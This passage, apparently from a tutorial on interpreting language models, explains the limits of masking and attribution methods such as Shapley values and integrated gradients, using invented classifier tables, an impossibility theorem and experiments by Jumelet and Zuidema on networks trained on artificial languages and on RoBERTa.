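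Of the models tested, the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI had both the lowest unwanted and the lowest wanted sensitivity to changes in context. It mostly failed to change its answer when a new context, such as a negation, required it to. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that it answers "implies" whenever the second term is more general, whatever the context. Further training on HELP, a small dataset about this kind of inference, greatly increased its wanted sensitivity. But its accuracy on MNLI, scored only on whether it recognised an implication, fell from 94% to 67%.

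A model can have ideal sensitivities to context and still give wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "implies" for every sentence without a negation and "does not imply" for every sentence with one, whatever the terms are. Its wanted sensitivity to context is 1 and its unwanted sensitivity is 0, yet it wrongly answers that having sugar implies having brown sugar. The measure counts changed answers without checking whether the new answer is correct. Changing the terms would expose this model, since its answer would never change. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such shortcuts separately.

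### From effects to a rule

The words in a text can have the same effects on two models that follow different rules. The table gives invented probabilities that three classifiers assign to "positive" for a review that calls a film "funny" and "moving".

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "funny" only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
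| "moving" only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Masking either word alone lowers the outputs of both A and B by 0.20. But A starts at 0.50 and adds 0.20 for each word of praise, while B starts at 0.70 and adds 0.20 only if both words are present. Adding "funny" to a new review with neither word therefore raises A's output to 0.70 but leaves B's unchanged.

Masking both words tells them apart, because A falls to 0.50 and B stays at 0.70. With f and m equal to 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a masked one, the difference between them is

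B − A = 0.20 × (1 − f) × (1 − m)

Consider a product of two factors, each of which is zero when its word is present. The product is zero unless both words are missing, so adding it to any classifier doesn't change the effect of masking any single word in the full text. With a third factor for another word, the original and modified classifiers would differ only when all three words were masked, so masking two at a time would not reveal the difference either.

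As with redundant words, averaging over maskings doesn't solve the problem. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.10 in both B and C, although only C adds 0.10 per word. Masking "funny" alone distinguishes them, because it lowers B's output by 0.20 and C's by 0.10.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, no test based only on complete and linear attribution scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output. These scores include SHAP and integrated gradients. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over reference inputs. They are linear if each feature gets the score it would have alone whenever the model just adds up separate contributions.

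For example, suppose a model with one input outputs 0 at the reference value of 0, rises to 5 when the input is 2, and falls to 4 when the input is 3. A complete score for the input 3 has to be +4 because it covers the total change in output from the reference value. The question is how the output responds to a further change in the input, and increasing the input slightly above 3 lowers the output.

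The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, and the problem may be less severe for trained networks. It also assumes inputs that vary continuously, such as embedding coordinates, so it doesn't directly apply to words that are either present or absent. Classifiers B and C show that the same ambiguity can arise with such words. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it.

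For a 20-word text, the full text and the 20 single-word maskings give 21 outputs, but the outputs for the other 1,048,555 possible maskings remain unknown. Two candidate rules for how the model decides usually disagree on some of these, so running those maskings can distinguish the rules. Even a complete set of maskings doesn't test the effect of word order or of words that the text doesn't contain. A fourth classifier could match A on every masking of this review and still treat "not funny" quite differently, and detecting that difference would require new texts.

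### Models whose rule is known

With most trained models, nobody can check a proposed rule against the true one. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial languages. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. In another, round and square brackets have to close in the right order. The networks were 100% accurate on both training and test strings, which is strong evidence that they had learned the rules.

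Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether methods for measuring interactions could find symbols that depend on each other, such as an opening bracket and its partner. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the true partner's position on a scale from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). Random scores would give about 0.5. The table shows results for the LSTM networks. "Valid strings" means that the replacement symbols came from other valid strings, and "other type" means that round brackets replaced square ones and vice versa.

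| Method | First two symbols, zero vector | First two symbols, valid strings | Brackets, zero vector | Brackets, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

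The two Shapley indices average interactions over many maskings. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives. Archipelago puts a pair of symbols into a reference string and measures how the output changes.

No method recovered either rule perfectly with zero vectors, although the networks had learned both. The string "([])" shows why swapping the bracket type works so well. The network outputs 1 for this string. Swapping only the first or only the last bracket creates a mismatch, so the output is 0. Swapping both gives "", which is valid again. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets that are not partners, swapping both still leaves mismatches, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Partners stand out because the replacement respects the rule when it changes both of them. (Removing both partners changes the output less than removing two other brackets. The printed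 formula for that method would rank partners last, so the reported ranks presumably reverse its sign.)

The best replacement depends on the method. On the first language, Archipelago scored 0.24 with valid reference strings but 1.00 with invalid ones. Putting a matching pair into a string makes an invalid string valid, but a valid string just stays valid.

Swapping bracket types requires already knowing the rule. A more general method is to draw replacements that fit the remaining symbols, and with it the Shapley indices scored 0.99 on brackets. Janzing and colleagues objected to such replacements for measuring a word's individual effect, but the replacements can evidently still help to find pairs. Drawing all the missing symbols together from the training strings, without regard to the remaining ones, gave scores of 0.92 and 0.95. On a third language, made up of palindromes, the Shapley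 indices scored 1.00 with both methods of drawing replacements.

Even a perfect score only identifies which symbols depend on each other. The first two symbols would also interact if the rule required them to differ. With three possible symbols, running all nine combinations shows that the first two must match, since the network accepts "aa", "bb" and "cc" and rejects the other six. Further runs can check that the later symbols don't matter.

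Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows the rule this classifier follows, so they checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "sugar" in "the sugar". The best score, 0.76, came from removing both words and using padding as the reference state. With replacements drawn from ordinary text, the same method scored 0.49 to 0.52, about the same as chance. Zero vectors had done badly on the artificial languages but gave some of the highest scores here.

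Success on a known rule therefore did not predict which method and reference state would agree best with English grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the methods may not transfer from small networks to large ones, or that RoBERTa may rely less on these grammatical links than they had assumed. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because a method could score low while accurately describing a model that uses some other rule.
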